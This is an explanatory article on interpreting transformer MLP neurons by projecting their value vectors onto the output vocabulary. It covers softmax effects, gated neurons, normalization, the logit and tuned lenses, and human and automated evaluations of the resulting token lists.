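# Reading MLP neurons through the output vocabulary: how transformer layers promote and suppress tokens

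## How an MLP layer adds to a prediction

Vocabulary reading is a method for interpreting individual neurons in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the model's running calculation, scaled by an amount that depends on the text. Multiplying the fixed vector by the model's output matrix gives a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Researchers look at the highest and lowest scores and describe the neuron as, for example, promoting words for drinks or suppressing pronouns.

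### From text to probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of the early research examined, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

A transformer keeps a vector for every token position in the text. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector is a list of 768 numbers. Researchers call it the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds something to it. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the working parts of language models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe each transformer block as two additions. First, an attention layer adds information from other positions. Then an MLP layer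 (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward layer") adds something computed from the vector at that position alone. In the standard design, the MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, when most interpretability work was still about attention.

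After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one vector per token, and the dot product of a token's unembedding vector with the residual stream is that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(t) = exp(logit of t) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

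Every token's probability therefore depends on every other token's logit, which matters in the worked example below.

### The layer as a sum over neurons

An MLP layer consists of a few thousand neurons working side by side. In the standard design, neuron i takes the dot product of the layer's input x with its own input weights kᵢ, then passes the result through an activation function f. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's coefficient, mᵢ. The neuron also has a second weight vector, vᵢ, which is as long as the residual stream. The layer multiplies each vᵢ by its coefficient and adds up the products (leaving out constant bias terms):

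MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call vᵢ a value vector and the product mᵢvᵢ a sub-update. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so it has 36,864 value vectors and produces that many sub-updates for every token. Most of them are small or zero. In a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia text, Geva and colleagues found that a typical input gave a nonzero coefficient to between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so each layer still adds up hundreds of vectors.

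The step from this sum to tokens needs only the fact that a dot product distributes over addition. Write uₜ for the unembedding vector of token t. Applying it to the residual stream just after the MLP layer gives

uₜ · (x + MLP(x)) = uₜ · x + m₁(uₜ · v₁) + m₂(uₜ · v₂) + … + mₙ(uₜ · vₙ)

So neuron i's direct contribution to the logit of token t is exactly mᵢ(uₜ · vᵢ), regardless of the layer's other neurons. The identity leaves out a normalization step before the real output and anything that later layers compute from the sub-update.

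Unlike the other factor in the product, the dot product uₜ · vᵢ depends only on the model's weights. Geva and colleagues call it a static score. A researcher can compute it for all 50,257 tokens without running the model on any text, and sorting the tokens by score gives the neuron's token list. In GPT-2, the top tokens on one list include *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda* and *burgers*, and those on another include *which*, *whose*, *where* and *who*.

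The model computes the coefficient mᵢ only when it processes an input. This single number multiplies the neuron's push on every token in the vocabulary, so a larger positive coefficient increases all the pushes in proportion and leaves the order of the list unchanged. The same list therefore serves for every input on which the coefficient is positive. But a list topped by "coffee" doesn't show whether the neuron fires on recipes, on café reviews or hardly ever, or whether its usual push is large enough to change a prediction.

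### Gated neurons and negative coefficients

Most current models use a modified neuron. Noam Shazeer tried several versions of it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), adapting a gated layer that Dauphin and colleagues had introduced in 2016. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, a gate vector gᵢ and a linear input vector wᵢ, and its coefficient is the product of two readings of the same input:

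mᵢ = f(x · gᵢ) × (x · wᵢ)

In the most common version, SwiGLU, f is the Swish function, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid and looks like a smoothed ReLU. GEGLU, the version in Google's Gemma models, uses the similar GELU function. Shazeer reduced the number of neurons by a third to offset the extra weights and keep his comparisons fair.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, describe SwiGLU as the default in modern large language models. They attribute its advantage mainly to faster training, because gating did little in their experiments to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call gated MLPs standard in recent open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and all the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they study use them. Gemma 3 27B, one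 of these models, has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons each, or about 1.3 million value vectors.

Gating does not change the output side of the neuron. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, defines a gated neuron's contribution as its scalar activation times its row of the output matrix, which is the same sub-update as before. The sum over neurons and the formula for the logits still apply.

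The sign of the coefficient does not carry over so neatly. With ReLU a coefficient is never negative, and with the GELU function in GPT-2 it can fall only slightly below zero. In those models the top of a neuron's list is, to a good approximation, what the neuron promotes whenever it fires strongly. A gated neuron has no such floor. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain the two cases. If the gate reading is strongly positive and the linear reading is too, the coefficient is large and positive, and the neuron adds its value vector to the residual stream. If the gate reading is strongly positive but the linear reading is strongly negative, the neuron subtracts the same vector. (A slightly negative gate reading also flips the sign, but only weakly, because Swish never goes below about −0.28.)

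Subtracting the vector reverses its effect on every token. It lowers the logits of tokens at the top of the list, which have positive static scores, and raises the logits of tokens at the bottom. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, large positive and large negative activations are about equally common, so they treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign.

Neuron 7312 in layer 41 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B fires on apologies. Its activation is 23.0 in the phrase "So first, my apologies for taking a month" and 12.75 in another passage about an apology. In the direction displayed, the neuron promotes "apologize", "apology", "apologies", "apologizing" and "apologized". The tokens it suppresses have no clear theme and include "Pension" and "érm". An activation of the opposite sign would suppress the apology words and promote the other tokens. We can't tell from the lists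 alone whether the neuron does much of this in practice, or whether it would matter if it did.

Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both a gated neuron's linear input weights and its value vector does not change its behavior, since the two minus signs cancel. Two models could compute identical outputs while one has "apology" at the top of a neuron's list and the other has it at the bottom. So "promoted tokens" is a meaningful label for a gated neuron only once someone has checked which sign the coefficient takes, and on what inputs.

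### A worked example

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens: dog, cat and cow. The tokens come from an illustration in the 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues, and the numbers are invented. Before the neuron acts, the logits are 2.0, 2.2 and 1.5, so cat has the highest logit. The neuron's static scores for the three tokens are +0.5, +0.1 and −0.2. On this input its coefficient is 2, so it adds 1.0 to dog and 0.2 to cat, and subtracts 0.4 from cow. The last two columns of the table show the same neuron with a coefficient of −2.

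| Token | Static score | Logit before | Probability before | Logit, coefficient 2 | Probability, coefficient 2 | Logit, coefficient −2 | Probability, coefficient −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 3.0 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| cat | +0.1 | 2.2 | 0.43 | 2.4 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| cow | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.9 | 0.40 |

With a coefficient of 2, dog replaces cat as the model's prediction. Cat's probability falls from 0.43 to 0.32, even though its logit rises from 2.2 to 2.4.

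The softmax accounts for this. Adding an amount to a logit multiplies the token's share by the exponential of that amount, and the softmax then rescales all the shares so that they sum to one. Here the multipliers are about 2.72 for dog, 1.22 for cat and 0.67 for cow. Their average, weighted by the probabilities before the update, is about 1.63. A token gains probability only if its multiplier exceeds that average, which requires a push of more than about 0.49. Cat's push is positive but only 0.2, so its probability falls.

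With a coefficient of −2, cat's logit falls by 0.2, but its probability rises from 0.43 to 0.44 because dog's logit falls much more. The probability of cow, which is at the bottom of the neuron's list, nearly doubles. A positive static score is therefore weaker evidence of promotion than it looks. A token is promoted in a useful sense only if its logit rises relative to those of its competitors, and which tokens are serious competitors depends on the text.

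### From whole states to single neurons

Researchers first read internal vectors this way at a coarser scale, using a technique called the logit lens. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though that layer were the last. Zhang and colleagues credit nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, with introducing it in 2020. In GPT-2, the lens sometimes produces nonsense at the earliest layers. Slightly later layers give shallow guesses, often of the right part of speech, and the top token frequently settles on the model's final answer well before the last layer.

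A network could in principle rotate its vectors from one layer to the next, computing the same outputs while making every intermediate state unreadable through the output matrix. The additive design probably makes this less likely, because a layer that only adds to the stream leaves most of the existing information in the same coordinates.

The logit lens shows what the stream holds at a given depth, but that state combines the output of every layer so far, so it can't show which component contributed a given token. In their 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues instead multiplied single value vectors from the 16-layer Wikipedia model by its output matrix and treated each result as a distribution over next words. They cautioned that the probabilities are not calibrated, because the coefficient rescales the vector on every input, though this doesn't change the ranking. They also noted that the procedure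 assumes, "naïvely" in their word, that all layers work in the same space as the output.

In a strict test of the idea, they found the training passage that gave each neuron its highest coefficient, then checked whether the next word in that passage was the top word on the neuron's list. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate climbed to 3.5%, thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance with a vocabulary of some 268,000 words, so the upper-layer lists do carry information about the next word. Even near the output, though, the top word did not match for the great majority of neurons.

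The account above, with its static scores and coefficients, comes from a 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues. They also make the broader claim that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts, such as breakfast or pronouns, and report that human annotators could recognize many of these concepts in the token lists. Reading value vectors through the vocabulary has since become a routine tool. It requires no labeled data or extra training, only a single matrix multiplication. But Zhang and colleagues class this evidence as correlational, since a high projection score does not establish that the model's behavior depends on the component.

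Using token lists as explanations raises two questions. Does a neuron, when it fires, change the model's output in the way its list suggests? And how much of a model's accuracy on facts, such as a country's capital or a person's employer, can the lists explain?

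## What the algebra guarantees and what it leaves out

The direct contribution mᵢ(uₜ · vᵢ) is exact for the residual stream at the point where the neuron writes to it. Every later layer, a final normalization and the softmax come between that point and the model's probabilities, and any of them can make a neuron's effect on the output differ from its token list.

### When a token's probability rises

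Suppose for now that no layer follows the neuron and that the normalization does nothing. Write p(t) for the probability of token t before the neuron acts and s(t) for the neuron's push on its logit, which is the coefficient times the static score. The softmax then gives a new probability of

p′(t) = p(t) · exp(s(t)) / A, where A = sum of p(j) · exp(s(j)) over every token j

A is the average of exp(s), weighted by the old probabilities. The token gains probability exactly when exp(s(t)) is larger than A, or equivalently when

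s(t) > log A

In the example with dog, cat and cow, this gives the threshold of about 0.49 for a coefficient of 2. With a coefficient of −2, the threshold is about −0.22. Cat's push is then −0.2, just above the threshold, so cat gains a little probability even though its logit falls.

The sign of a token's static score doesn't determine whether its probability rises or falls, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If we add 1 to all three static scores in the example, then with a coefficient of 2, every push and the threshold go up by 2. Cow now has a positive static score of 0.8, but its probability still drops from 0.21 to 0.09.

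Geva and colleagues (2022) state a looser rule, that a positive score increases a token's probability and a negative score decreases it. Their derivation treats the softmax denominator as a constant, but the denominator, though the same for every token, changes when the neuron fires. The rule is a good approximation if the neuron mainly pushes tokens that had almost no probability and gives likely tokens scores near zero, because the denominator then barely changes. It can fail when the neuron pushes the most likely tokens, and these cases matter most for the prediction.

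Two results always hold in this simplified setting. First, for any pair of tokens, the log of their probability ratio changes by exactly the difference between their pushes, regardless of the pushes on other tokens. Second, when the coefficient is positive, the token at the top of the list gains probability and the token at the bottom loses it, because an average lies between the largest and smallest values averaged.

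Tokens just below the top of a neuron's list have no such guarantee. In another invented example, the model already gives "drinks" a probability of 0.90 and "coffee" 0.05. A neuron adds 1.0 to the logit for "drinks", 0.8 to the logit for "coffee" and nothing to the others. The threshold for gaining probability is about 0.96, so "coffee" falls to 0.043 despite being second on the neuron's list. If the model had spread most of its probability over many unrelated words, both "drinks" and "coffee" would have gained.

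A token can therefore fall in the ranking even if no neuron lowers its logit. Geva and colleagues illustrate what they call elimination with an update that drops "cow" from first place to fifth, behind "dog", "cat", "goat" and "horse". An update that left the logit for "cow" unchanged and raised the other four enough would produce the same ranking.

### The final normalization

Before the unembedding matrix, most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size and multiply each of its coordinates by a learned number, the gain. Interpretability studies often leave this step out, as Zhang and colleagues do in their own equations, to keep the focus on how the parts add up. A version of the direct contribution that includes it comes from Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, a study of which components decide a prediction:

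contribution of neuron i to token t = mᵢ · vᵢ · [γ ⊙ (uₜ − ū)] / ρ

Here γ is the gain, ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and ρ is the size of the final residual stream, which the normalization divides by. The vector ū is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. Subtracting it removes the constant that the softmax would ignore anyway, so a score of zero now means "an average push" and not an arbitrary level. (In models that use LayerNorm, the normalization also subtracts the average of the residual stream's own coordinates, so a careful reading centers the value vector too.)

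The normalization gain can reorder a token list because it scales some coordinates more than others, but it is fixed after training, so a researcher can fold it into the unembedding matrix. Geva and colleagues left normalization out of their main analysis and report that their findings held when they included it.

The divisor ρ is harder to handle because it depends on everything the model has written on that input, including the neuron's own sub-update. With ρ held at the value it took on a particular input, the contributions add up exactly. But a neuron that changes ρ changes every logit, including those of tokens to which it contributes nothing directly. Doubling ρ in the three-token example would halve the original logits to 1.0, 1.1 and 0.75. The order would stay the same, but the prediction would flatten, raising the probability of cow from 0.21 to 0.27. Some late neurons, called entropy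 neurons, act largely by changing ρ.

One neuron among tens of thousands usually has little influence on ρ, but removing many components together shrinks the stream and inflates the remaining logits. Oskin therefore measures damage by the margin, the gap between the predicted token's logit and its nearest competitor's. In the study's main model, the raw logit and the margin disagreed about the direction of an effect in only 3% of cases at a typical number of removals, but in some other models they disagreed in up to 45%.

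### Direct and indirect paths

A value vector stays in the residual stream after the neuron has written it, and later layers compute with it. Write h for the stream without the neuron's sub-update mv, and G for everything the later layers add, which depends on the stream they receive. The neuron changes the final state by

mv + [G(h + mv) − G(h)]

The vocabulary reading covers the first term, the direct path. The bracket is the indirect path, which contains whatever later neurons do differently because this one fired. It can reinforce the direct term, cancel it or be unrelated to it. Attention layers can also copy information from the sub-update to later positions in the text and change predictions there. The direct contribution at the original position does not include these changes.

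The indirect path matters more for neurons in earlier layers. Oskin used a 12-layer model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, added a small vector to the residual stream at a tenth of the positions in a text, and compared that vector with the change it had caused by the end of the model. For vectors added before layer 2, the cosine similarity between the added vector and the final change was about 0.11, so the change pointed almost entirely in other directions. For vectors added just before the last layer, the similarity was between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of vector. Oskin chose these vectors for the test and did not use the model's own value vectors, but a value vector written at the same depth passes through the same layers.

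In Oskin's main model, removing the components that contribute most to a predicted token lowered its logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their direct contributions. The drop would equal the full sum if removing them had no other effect. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, in which the remaining components compute something different once the others are gone. Removal also shrinks the divisor, which would offset some of the drop, so self-repair may not explain the whole shortfall.

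Direct contributions also overstate the importance of late layers. The later half of the same model got about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from each half changed similar shares of predictions (32% and 29%).

In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained a 405-million-parameter model three times from different random starting points and examined every neuron to count how many have a sizeable effect on the output. Only one in twelve moved the next-token logits by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two, and five out of six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Seven in ten neurons stayed below that cutoff while later layers used their output. They conclude that the vocabulary reading describes one neuron in twelve. That figure depends on the cutoff, and the other eleven have some direct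 effect, but a token list would describe a minor part of what most neurons in this model do.

### Coordinates that change with depth

The additive design encourages all layers to use the same coordinates as the output but doesn't enforce it, and in some models they don't. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but struggles on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and OPT, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token instead of a plausible next word. The lens was also biased: in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, its average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of a small and a very large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

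Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned translation in front of the unembedding matrix. For each layer ℓ it has a matrix A and a vector b:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts A and b to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The vector b approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. The resulting predictions were much less biased and closer to the model's output throughout. They also depended on features that the model uses. In one layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the effects of erasing directions on the tuned lens's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the effects on the model's output.

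This success with whole states doesn't clearly carry over to single neurons. Belrose and colleagues also read weight vectors through the tuned lens and scored each token list by how similar its words were to one another. For MLP value vectors in a small Pythia model, the lists averaged 0.163, against 0.153 for randomly shuffled weights. With the ordinary unembedding matrix, the averages were 0.080 and 0.069. The tuned lens made the lists look more coherent for both real and shuffled weights, but it didn't widen the gap between them. Both methods did poorly in early tests on larger models.

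A tuned list also mixes the neuron's direct contribution with what usually follows from such a direction, because the translation applied to the value vector learns to predict the final output. The list may be useful, but it doesn't show the direct contribution alone.

Some models, including GPT-2, have tied embeddings, which means they use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score tokens at the output. This makes early-layer readings easier to recognize but also easier to misread, because a recognizable token may be left over from the input rather than a prediction of the next word. This could explain the input tokens that Belrose and colleagues saw, although they don't attribute the problem to tying. Tying does not by itself keep the input token in the residual stream. In Oskin's tied model, its trace was gone within a single layer, and the token to be predicted didn't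 appear until layer 8 of 12.

An earlier paper, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), measured how late in the network the output is written. It converted each layer's addition into vocabulary scores and measured the angle between those scores and the model's final logits, where 0° means perfect agreement and 90° means no relation. MLP layers stayed near 85° through the body of the network and reached about 55° only at the end, while attention layers stayed between 75° and 96° throughout. Over the layers where the answer appeared, the best possible rotation of the earlier state accounted for only 38% of the change, so the model seems to add the answer late rather than rotate existing content toward the output.

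An unembedding matrix with 50,257 token vectors in a 768-dimensional space will normally turn any direction into nonzero scores for some tokens. Oskin's description of the middle layers as working in directions that the matrix discards is therefore a little too strong. An angle near 90° shows that a layer's addition doesn't favor the eventual answer, but the addition could still raise the scores of a coherent set of other tokens.

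A test in *Through the Looking Glass* shows how much the choice of coordinates can matter. Oskin took pairs of components in the middle of the network, where one writes and a later one reads, and checked whether the tokens associated with the writer matched those that drive the reader. Scoring the writer through the unembedding matrix and the reader in its own layer's coordinates gave a correlation of −0.02. Scoring both in the reader's coordinates gave +0.28, and the links beat a random control in 76% of cases.

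The reader's coordinates came from a table that required no training. To build it, Oskin inserted each token into the same position in a set of texts and averaged the vectors that reached the layer's MLP. The correlation of 0.28 is modest, and the test concerns communication inside the model, not the effect on the output. But someone who tried only the unembedding matrix would have concluded there was no link.

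### Reading every weight matrix

The most ambitious use of the vocabulary reading extends it to all of a transformer's weights. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, start from an identity. If E is the matrix that converts a residual stream vector into token scores, and E′ undoes it, then a neuron's dot product with its input can be rewritten as

x · k = (xE) · (E′k)

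The first factor is a list of token scores for the input, and the second is the same kind of list for the neuron's input weights k. The same step turns an attention head's weights into a table of scores for pairs of tokens. Value vectors don't need it, because the layer adds them to the residual stream and E applies to them directly.

The identity is exact, but it would be exact for any matrix that can be undone, so it doesn't show that the token lists mean anything. Whether they do depends on whether the few top tokens a person can read represent the whole vector, and they don't when E′ is the pseudo-inverse, the standard choice. Dar and colleagues therefore use the transpose of E, which scores k against each token's embedding. This gives more representative lists, but the identity is then only approximate.

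Hand-picked attention heads from the 384 in GPT-2 medium paired tokens by gender, geography or spelling. In about 5% of neurons, the input weights and the value vector shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens, while two random lists would share almost none. The shared topics included months and bodily organs.

Stronger support came from two copies of BERT, an older language model, trained from different random starting points. When their weights were projected into vocabulary space, each layer of one copy tended to match the same layer of the other. Without the projection, the matching looked random. So projecting weights into vocabulary space can reveal information in them, at least in aggregate. Transferring a trained movie-review classifier between two GPT-2 models through vocabulary space worked less reliably. In 3 of 11 attempts, the transferred classifier reached about 70% accuracy,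 where guessing gives 50%.

For individual neurons, the method looks weakest on the input side. Oskin measured which eight tokens, out of 512 common ones, most strongly activated each neuron in the 12-layer model. Reading the neuron's input weights through the vocabulary recovered 7% of these tokens, against 1.6% by chance. Using the layer's own token table recovered about 59%. The model had tied embeddings, which should have favored the vocabulary reading.

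### Directions that dominate the list

The unembedding matrix also amplifies some directions far more than others. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a number for how strongly movement along it changes the logits. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) applied this to Meta's Llama 2 models and found that one direction was much stronger than the rest and closely tracked how common each token is.

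A small component along that direction is enough to fill a value vector's list with common or rare tokens and hide any more specific pattern. Tokens whose vectors lie unusually far from the average cause a similar problem, because they score highly for almost any vector. Oskin estimated how often a predicted token would land in a component's top 100 for this reason alone, at 0.5% to 13% depending on the model. A coherent list, or one that contains the right answer, is therefore weak evidence without a comparison to a baseline from the same model.

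Oh and colleagues remove the strongest one, four or eight directions before making the list. The filtered list may be easier to read, but it describes less of the neuron's effect. If a neuron pushes the model toward common words, that push reaches the output, but the list leaves it out.

Directions at the other end of the scale barely change any logit. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) warns that output-based measures will undercount computation in these directions. Cancedda calls the weakest 5% of directions "dark" and tested whether they matter by filtering parts of the spectrum out of a running model. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, an early MLP layer writes a very large, almost entirely dark vector at the first position of every text. Attention heads attend to this position when they have no useful information to retrieve, a mechanism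 known as an attention sink.

Filters that removed this signal could make the model produce repetitive nonsense. Yet when Cancedda kept the darkest 5% of directions and removed the next-darkest 25% about a third of the way through the network, the model's average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. The token scores of that early MLP output could still be ranked, but the ranking wouldn't show why the model needs the output.

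## Token lists judged by people and by language models

An early test of token lists compared them with the texts that make the neurons fire. In their 2020 study of the 16-layer Wikipedia model, Geva and colleagues sampled 10 neurons from each layer and collected the 25 passages that gave each neuron its highest coefficients. For each neuron, one graduate student looked for patterns shared by at least three passages. Every neuron had at least one such pattern, and the average was 3.6. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one neuron in layer 1 fired on passages ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, the passages more often shared a topic, such as television shows, but few of the same words.

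The triggers were therefore usually recognizable, but the top word on a neuron's list seldom came next in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly, even in the upper layers. This test is strict because it requires an exact match with a single passage. A looser measure, how high the actual next word ranked on the list, also improved with depth.

Geva and colleagues then took the 100 value vectors whose lists were most dominated by a single word, 97 of them from layers 11 to 16, and checked 50 passages that triggered each one. For 46 of the 100, the top word came next in at least one passage. A neuron in layer 15 has "part" at the top of its list, and "part" came next in 92% of its passages, including one that ends "owing in large part". For a neuron in layer 12 with "jail" at the top, the rate was 4% (two of 50 passages). The two published examples with the highest rates both involve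 set phrases, "in large part" and "ship of the line". The neurons that matched look like stored continuations, but the 100 were a favorable selection from 65,536, and more than half of them had no match.

### What graduate students found in the lists

In 2022, Geva and colleagues tested whether people who see only a token list can find a theme in it. They used the same Wikipedia model, which they call WikiLM, and the smallest GPT-2. They sampled ten value vectors at random from each layer, which gave 160 lists from WikiLM and 120 from GPT-2. Graduate students in natural language processing read the top 30 tokens on each list and marked any pattern that covered at least four tokens. They labeled each pattern as semantic (mammals, for instance) or syntactic (past-tense verbs). For WikiLM they had a third label, names, because names make up a large part of its vocabulary.

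The table shows the share of tokens that the annotators linked to some pattern. Stopwords are very common words such as "the" and "of", and here they also include punctuation.

| Source of the token list | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 39.4% | 46% |
| Whole-layer outputs, stopwords excluded | 19.7% | 11.8% |

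Real value vectors gave clearly more coherent token lists than random ones in both models, but annotators also found patterns in the lists from random vectors. These patterns can be real even though the vectors have no function, because words used in similar ways tend to have similar unembedding vectors. A random direction that happens to favor one surname will often favor others.

The kinds of pattern matter more than the totals. In WikiLM, every pattern in the random lists consisted of names. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the tokens from real vectors belonged to a semantic pattern, compared with 4% of those from random vectors. Subtracting these shares from the totals leaves about 12% syntactic tokens for both real and random vectors. For GPT-2, a list full of plurals or past-tense verbs is therefore little evidence that a vector is meaningful, and the stronger evidence comes from lists with a shared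 topic.

The baseline is also small, with ten random vectors per model, or 300 tokens, so the 4% is only 12 tokens. Geva and colleagues drew the random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. The gap was much narrower when Belrose and colleagues used shuffled weights for comparison and scored the lists automatically. The size of the gap evidently depends on the model and on how coherence is measured.

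Adding up a layer's sub-updates hides most of the themes. When annotators read ten whole-layer outputs per layer, many of the patterns they found were stopwords. With the stopword patterns excluded, the token lists were slightly less coherent than lists from random vectors. In GPT-2, whole-layer outputs look more coherent than single neurons unless these patterns are excluded. Excluding them makes sense in a search for specific concepts, but promoting common words still affects the prediction.

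The 2020 study found a related mismatch between a layer's output and its neurons' token lists. In every layer of WikiLM, the top token of the whole output was not at the top of any of the 4,096 neurons' lists in at least 68% of examples.

### A slow task with little context

Annotators took 8.5 minutes per list on average. At that rate, annotating all 36,864 value vectors in the smallest GPT-2 would take about 5,200 hours, and annotating the 1.3 million in Gemma 3 27B would take about 189,000 hours.

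The annotators also saw only isolated tokens, many of them rare words, words with several meanings, or word fragments. One list from a larger GPT-2 model includes "parency" and "iquette" alongside "transparency" and "modesty". Some patterns, such as villages in Europe near rivers, required specialist knowledge to recognize. Geva and colleagues conclude that their results underestimate how often the lists contain concepts.

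For WikiLM, each word came with a short definition from a dictionary or Wikipedia to help the annotators, but these definitions could mislead. In the one fully worked example, from layer 6, the annotator assigned 24 of the 30 words, including "front", "rear", "aft" and "upstream", to a pattern called "positions/ directions". The annotator left out "hind", which would also fit, perhaps because the attached definition describes a fish. The annotator also wrongly counted "naming" as a second pattern, although it covers only "Name", "surname" and "name", and the rule requires four tokens. The rule is lenient, since a list can count as having a concept when 26 of its 30 tokens are unrelated to it. So it isn't clear that the published shares are too low.

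The annotators found patterns at every depth, covering 40% to 70% of the tokens in WikiLM's layers and 20% to 65% in GPT-2's. Yet in layers 1 to 10 of WikiLM, the top word almost never came next in the text that triggered the neuron. Geva and colleagues take this to mean that value vectors represent general concepts and don't favor particular next words. But later layers might instead use these vectors for something unrelated to predicting the listed words. Annotation can't distinguish between these explanations, because the annotators saw neither the coefficients nor the model's predictions and so could judge only whether a list was coherent, not whether the model used it.

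### Descriptions written by language models

Language models can do this reading much faster. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons from texts that activated them, and this became the usual approach. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that such descriptions cover only half of what a neuron does. They compared three kinds of evidence, giving each to GPT-4o mini and asking it for a short description:

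- **Activating texts:** the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly.
- **Token list:** the top and bottom 50 tokens from the vocabulary reading, with the final normalization included.
- **Measured token changes:** the tokens whose logits change most, on average, when the neuron is held at a high value while the model processes 32 random snippets of text. Unlike the token list, this includes indirect effects.

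Every description was scored twice. For the input test, another language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the neuron's average peak activation was higher on the first five than on the other five.

For the output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues held the neuron at four fixed values, two positive and two negative, while the model continued three open-ended prompts such as "I think". They repeated this with two randomly chosen neurons. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

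The table gives pass rates in percent for 2,560 neurons from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from the MLP layers of the base Llama 3.1 8B. SAEs are separate networks that break a model's internal state into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each SAE feature has an output vector that can be read through the vocabulary like a value vector.

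| Evidence for the description | Neurons, input test | Neurons, output test | SAE features, input test | SAE features, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 85.6 | 36.9 | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| Activating texts, best of several drafts | 89.8 | 39.0 | – | – |
| Token list | 71.2 | 45.8 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| Measured token changes | 74.0 | 43.8 | 25.4 | 53.1 |

For neurons, activating texts better predicted what triggers the neuron, while token lists better predicted its effect on the output. The second row comes from a more elaborate method by the research group Transluce, which writes several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. This method improved the input score but barely improved the output score.

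The judge's 45.8% accuracy with token lists is still modest. If it recognized some neurons with certainty and guessed on the rest, it would have recognized about 19% of all neurons from their token lists and 5% from their activating texts. Accuracy with token lists improved with layer depth, as the growing share of direct effects would suggest.

The input scores need a similar correction. A neuron's average activations on two sets of sentences are almost never equal, so even an uninformative description should pass about half the time. SAE features are usually at zero and ties count as failures, so an uninformative description of a feature should pass much less often. The 71.2% for neurons is therefore only about 21 points above the score expected from an uninformative description, although the token list carries some information about what activates a neuron.

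Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that output-based descriptions generally do better on the output test. Their results clearly support this for neurons but are less consistent for SAE features. For the SAE features in the table, descriptions based on the token list and on the activating texts scored within the margin of error of each other. Combining all the evidence usually improved the descriptions, but no combination beat the token list alone on the output test for neurons.

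### Why the two sides differ

The architecture doesn't require a neuron's input weights and its value vector to concern the same words. One of the SAE features, for example, activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes tokens about war. Neither description is enough to work out the other, but they make sense together because the feature supplies "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

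Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described complementary aspects, as in the war example, and for another 23% the token list expressed a broader version of the concept in the texts. The remaining 13% had descriptions with no clear relation. The sample included only features whose descriptions had passed both tests, so the share of unrelated pairs could be higher among features in general.

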